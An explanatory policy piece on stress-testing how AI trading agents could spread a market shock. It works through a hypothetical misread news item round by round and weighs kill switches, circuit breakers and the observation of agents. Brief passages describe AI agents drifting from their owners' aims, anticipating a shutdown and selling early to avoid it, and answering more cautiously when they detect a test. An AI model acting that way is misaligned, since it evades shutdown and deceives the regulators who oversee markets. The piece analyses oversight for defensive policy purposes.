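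Firms' own tests seem limited so far. According to KPMG (2026), more than nine in ten banking executives said they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half had run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG has an interest in finding gaps because it advises banks on these matters, but the executives' confidence is hard to justify if their firms have hardly tested for such a disruption.

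### A misread news item, round by round

The same method could test how markets would cope with a faulty AI model. In one hypothetical scenario, a telephone company announces that it is suspending dividend payments. A foundation model that many hedge funds use misreads this to mean that the company is suspending payments on its bonds, and it marks down the bonds of similar companies too.

The funds hold £100 billion of these bonds. They paid for them with £92 billion of loans and £8 billion of their own money. Their lenders require them to have own money worth at least 6 percent of the bonds, and the bonds serve as collateral, which the lenders can sell if a fund does not repay. The most the funds can hold is therefore

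largest holding = own money ÷ share required by lenders

To keep the arithmetic simple, every £10 billion of sales lowers bond prices by 0.5 percent, and the funds sell at the lower price.

| Round | Bonds sold | Funds' own money afterwards | Bonds still held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the news | – | £8.0 billion | £100.0 billion |
| 1. Agents misread the news | £20.0 billion | £7.0 billion | £79.2 billion |
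| 2. Lenders demand more collateral | – | £7.0 billion | £79.2 billion |
| 3. Funds sell to meet the demand | £9.2 billion | £6.6 billion | £69.6 billion |
| 4. New losses force further sales | £4.7 billion | £6.5 billion | £64.7 billion |

In round 1, the funds report that their agents would sell a fifth of the bonds, which lowers prices by 1 percent. The Bank would learn how many funds depend on the same model and whether anyone would read the announcement before the orders went out. It would also learn whether the insurers and pension funds that might buy cheap bonds use the same model, in which case they would not buy.

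In round 2, the Bank tells the lenders that prices have fallen but not why. The lenders raise the required share from 6 to 10 percent, so the funds can hold at most 7 ÷ 0.10 = £70 billion of bonds. This round would reveal how lenders set their terms and whether they would all tighten them at once. It also shows that the size of the increase forces the further sales, because the funds would not have had to sell any more bonds if the lenders had asked for 8.8 percent or less.

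**Round 3.** The funds are £0.9 billion short of what the lenders require, but they have to sell £9.2 billion of bonds to close the gap because most of the money from each sale repays the loan on that bond. The answers would show how much spare cash the funds have and what else they might sell. Selling government bonds instead would spread the trouble to a market where no AI had made a mistake.

**Round 4.** The sales in round 3 cause new losses, which reduce the amount of bonds the funds can hold. The funds sell another £4.7 billion in smaller and smaller steps until they meet the lenders' terms. This round would show whether the selling dies out or accelerates. In total, the funds sell about £34 billion of bonds, of which the misreading directly caused only £20 billion.

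The Bank could add a fifth round in which the company explains that it never stopped paying its bondholders. The agents might try to buy the bonds back, but the funds would be at their borrowing limit. Correcting the mistake would therefore not undo its effects until the lenders relaxed their terms or other investors bought the bonds.

The result depends heavily on how far sales move prices. If every £10 billion of sales lowered prices by 1 percent instead of 0.5, total sales would be about £62 billion. The Bank would need to run the rounds with several values for this price effect, because nobody knows which one would apply in a panic.

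Leveraged funds do sell this way, although the consequences can be mild. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds reduced their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21 percent. Their selling amplified the rise in bond yields, but the FPC found that markets absorbed the sales, partly because funds could still borrow against their bonds.

### Breeden's case for observing and containing agents

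In the scenario, even a fund with a well-tested model would suffer from the other funds' sales. Breeden argued in her June speech that authorities can no longer ask only whether firms can use models well, but must also ask whether the system can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour.

She gave two reasons. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis, and their objectives could drift from what their owners or the public want. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do. She acknowledged that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but said this could change quickly.

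To observe the first round of the scenario as it happened, an authority would have to see within minutes that most of the sell orders came from agents running on the same model. Order records do not currently identify the model. The authority could make this possible by requiring firms in advance to register their agents and label the agents' orders.

Containment could begin with the goals firms give their agents. Breeden asked whether these could include public policy aims. For example, a fund could tell its agent to sell more slowly when prices are already falling fast. But the fund would lose money if its competitors' agents kept selling at full speed, so few firms would do this voluntarily.

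She also asked whether authorities need a way to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She compared this to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, and kill switches, which shut down a particular trading system. US circuit breakers, for instance, normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day.

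### Would a market-wide stop work?

A pause would help most in round 1, when the whole problem is a misunderstanding. Fifteen minutes would be enough for a person to read the company's announcement. But Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, had already argued in December 2025 that firms cannot simply switch off AI systems they depend on to function, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

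Suppose the authorities in the scenario order every firm to stop using the faulty model. The mistaken sales would end, but some dealers also use the model to set their buying and selling prices, and lenders use it to value collateral. Without it, the dealers would withdraw their offers, and the lenders might demand extra collateral because they could no longer tell what the bonds were worth. The order would then have set off round 2 by itself.

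This objection is weaker while firms use agents mainly for research, and it will become stronger if agents replace the staff and older systems that could take over. A stop is therefore easier to prepare now than later. The Bank could test the objection by adding an exercise round in which it switches the model off and asks each firm what would stop working. Firms that could not operate without the model would need a backup.

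Danielsson also warned that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. If trading stops after a 7 percent fall in prices, an agent that expects to be trapped has a reason to sell after a 5 percent fall. If enough agents sell early for this reason, they could cause the halt.

Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund said at the same forum where Breeden spoke that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private markets, and in markets where trading is fragmented or takes place directly between firms instead of on an exchange. Funds mostly trade corporate bonds through many separate dealers, for example, so no single operator could have halted the sales in the scenario. If an exchange paused trading in the companies' shares, investors who wanted to reduce their risk might sell more of the bonds.

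A halt in trading also does not stop lenders from demanding collateral. If the authorities had somehow frozen the bond market after round 2, the funds would still have owed £0.9 billion but could not have sold bonds to raise it, and some might have defaulted. A workable halt would probably have to pause collateral demands as well, which would leave lenders with more of the risk.

One alternative would work outside exchanges by restricting payments, which every trade eventually requires. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, suggests that authorities could withdraw agents' access to systems such as Visa and SWIFT, a de facto kill switch for agents that rely on them. The same objection about dependence would apply, and the restriction would miss agents that log in with a customer's password.

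Danielsson proposes that central banks support markets under rules they announce in advance. If a central bank commits to stepping in once prices have fallen by, say, 10 percent, agents have no reason to adopt strategies that profit only if prices fall further. That would reduce the incentive to run without switching anything off. But a badly designed rule would encourage funds to take more risk because they expect a rescue, and Danielsson recognises that traders could try to exploit it.

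A narrower stop may be more practical than a market-wide one. If the authorities knew which agents ran on the faulty version of the model, they could restrict only those agents' largest orders and leave the dealers' and lenders' systems running. This would require the kind of tracing the FPC called for in November.

### Imagined crises and human answers

Exercises can reveal weak links that have never failed, such as the lenders' reaction in round 2. They can do this months or years before a crisis, which leaves time to change a contract or arrange a backup. However, they don't indicate when the trigger will occur.

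Stress exercises also find only the weaknesses that the scenario touches. The exercise above would not reveal a fault that made agents buy too much, or one that spread through payments. Many planners would have left out a cause like the faulty CrowdStrike update, which came through firms' own security software. Officials can partly address this with a reverse stress test, in which they start from a disaster, such as a day without card payments, and work out what could have caused it, but the participants still have to think of the causes.

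A further problem with AI agents is that the people who fill in the answers may not know what their agents would do. Earlier exercises did not face this problem to the same degree. A risk manager might write that the fund would hold its bonds and wait for clarification, although its agent would sell within seconds. She could write this honestly, because the agent may never have encountered such an announcement. A firm may also choose answers that make it look prudent to its regulator.

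Running the scenario many times on a copy of the agent and recording its orders is better than relying on the agent's own account of its past decisions, which would be unreliable. The runs are repeated because identical agents can make different choices, as they did in the ECB's withdrawal experiment.

Danielsson would go further and connect the authority's AI directly to private firms' AI systems. The authority could then ask each system how it would respond to a shock, possibly without the firms sharing their data. It could run hundreds of scenarios in the time people now take to complete one, and would rely less on one designer's imagination. But a system that detected that it was being tested might answer more cautiously than it would act in a real shock.

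People also have far more time in an exercise than they would in a crisis. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A fund that says it would call its lenders may not have time to do so before its AI agent finishes selling. The Bank could set a realistic deadline for each round, such as four minutes for a fund to find the person who is allowed to switch the agent off.

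The Bank could partly check the answers against real episodes. If a fund said in an exercise that it would keep its bonds after a 2 percent fall in prices, the Bank could see what it did the next time prices fell by that much. If the fund sold, the Bank would have reason to distrust its other answers. Such comparisons work best for moderate falls, because severe ones are rare and a fund may have replaced its agent by the time one occurs.
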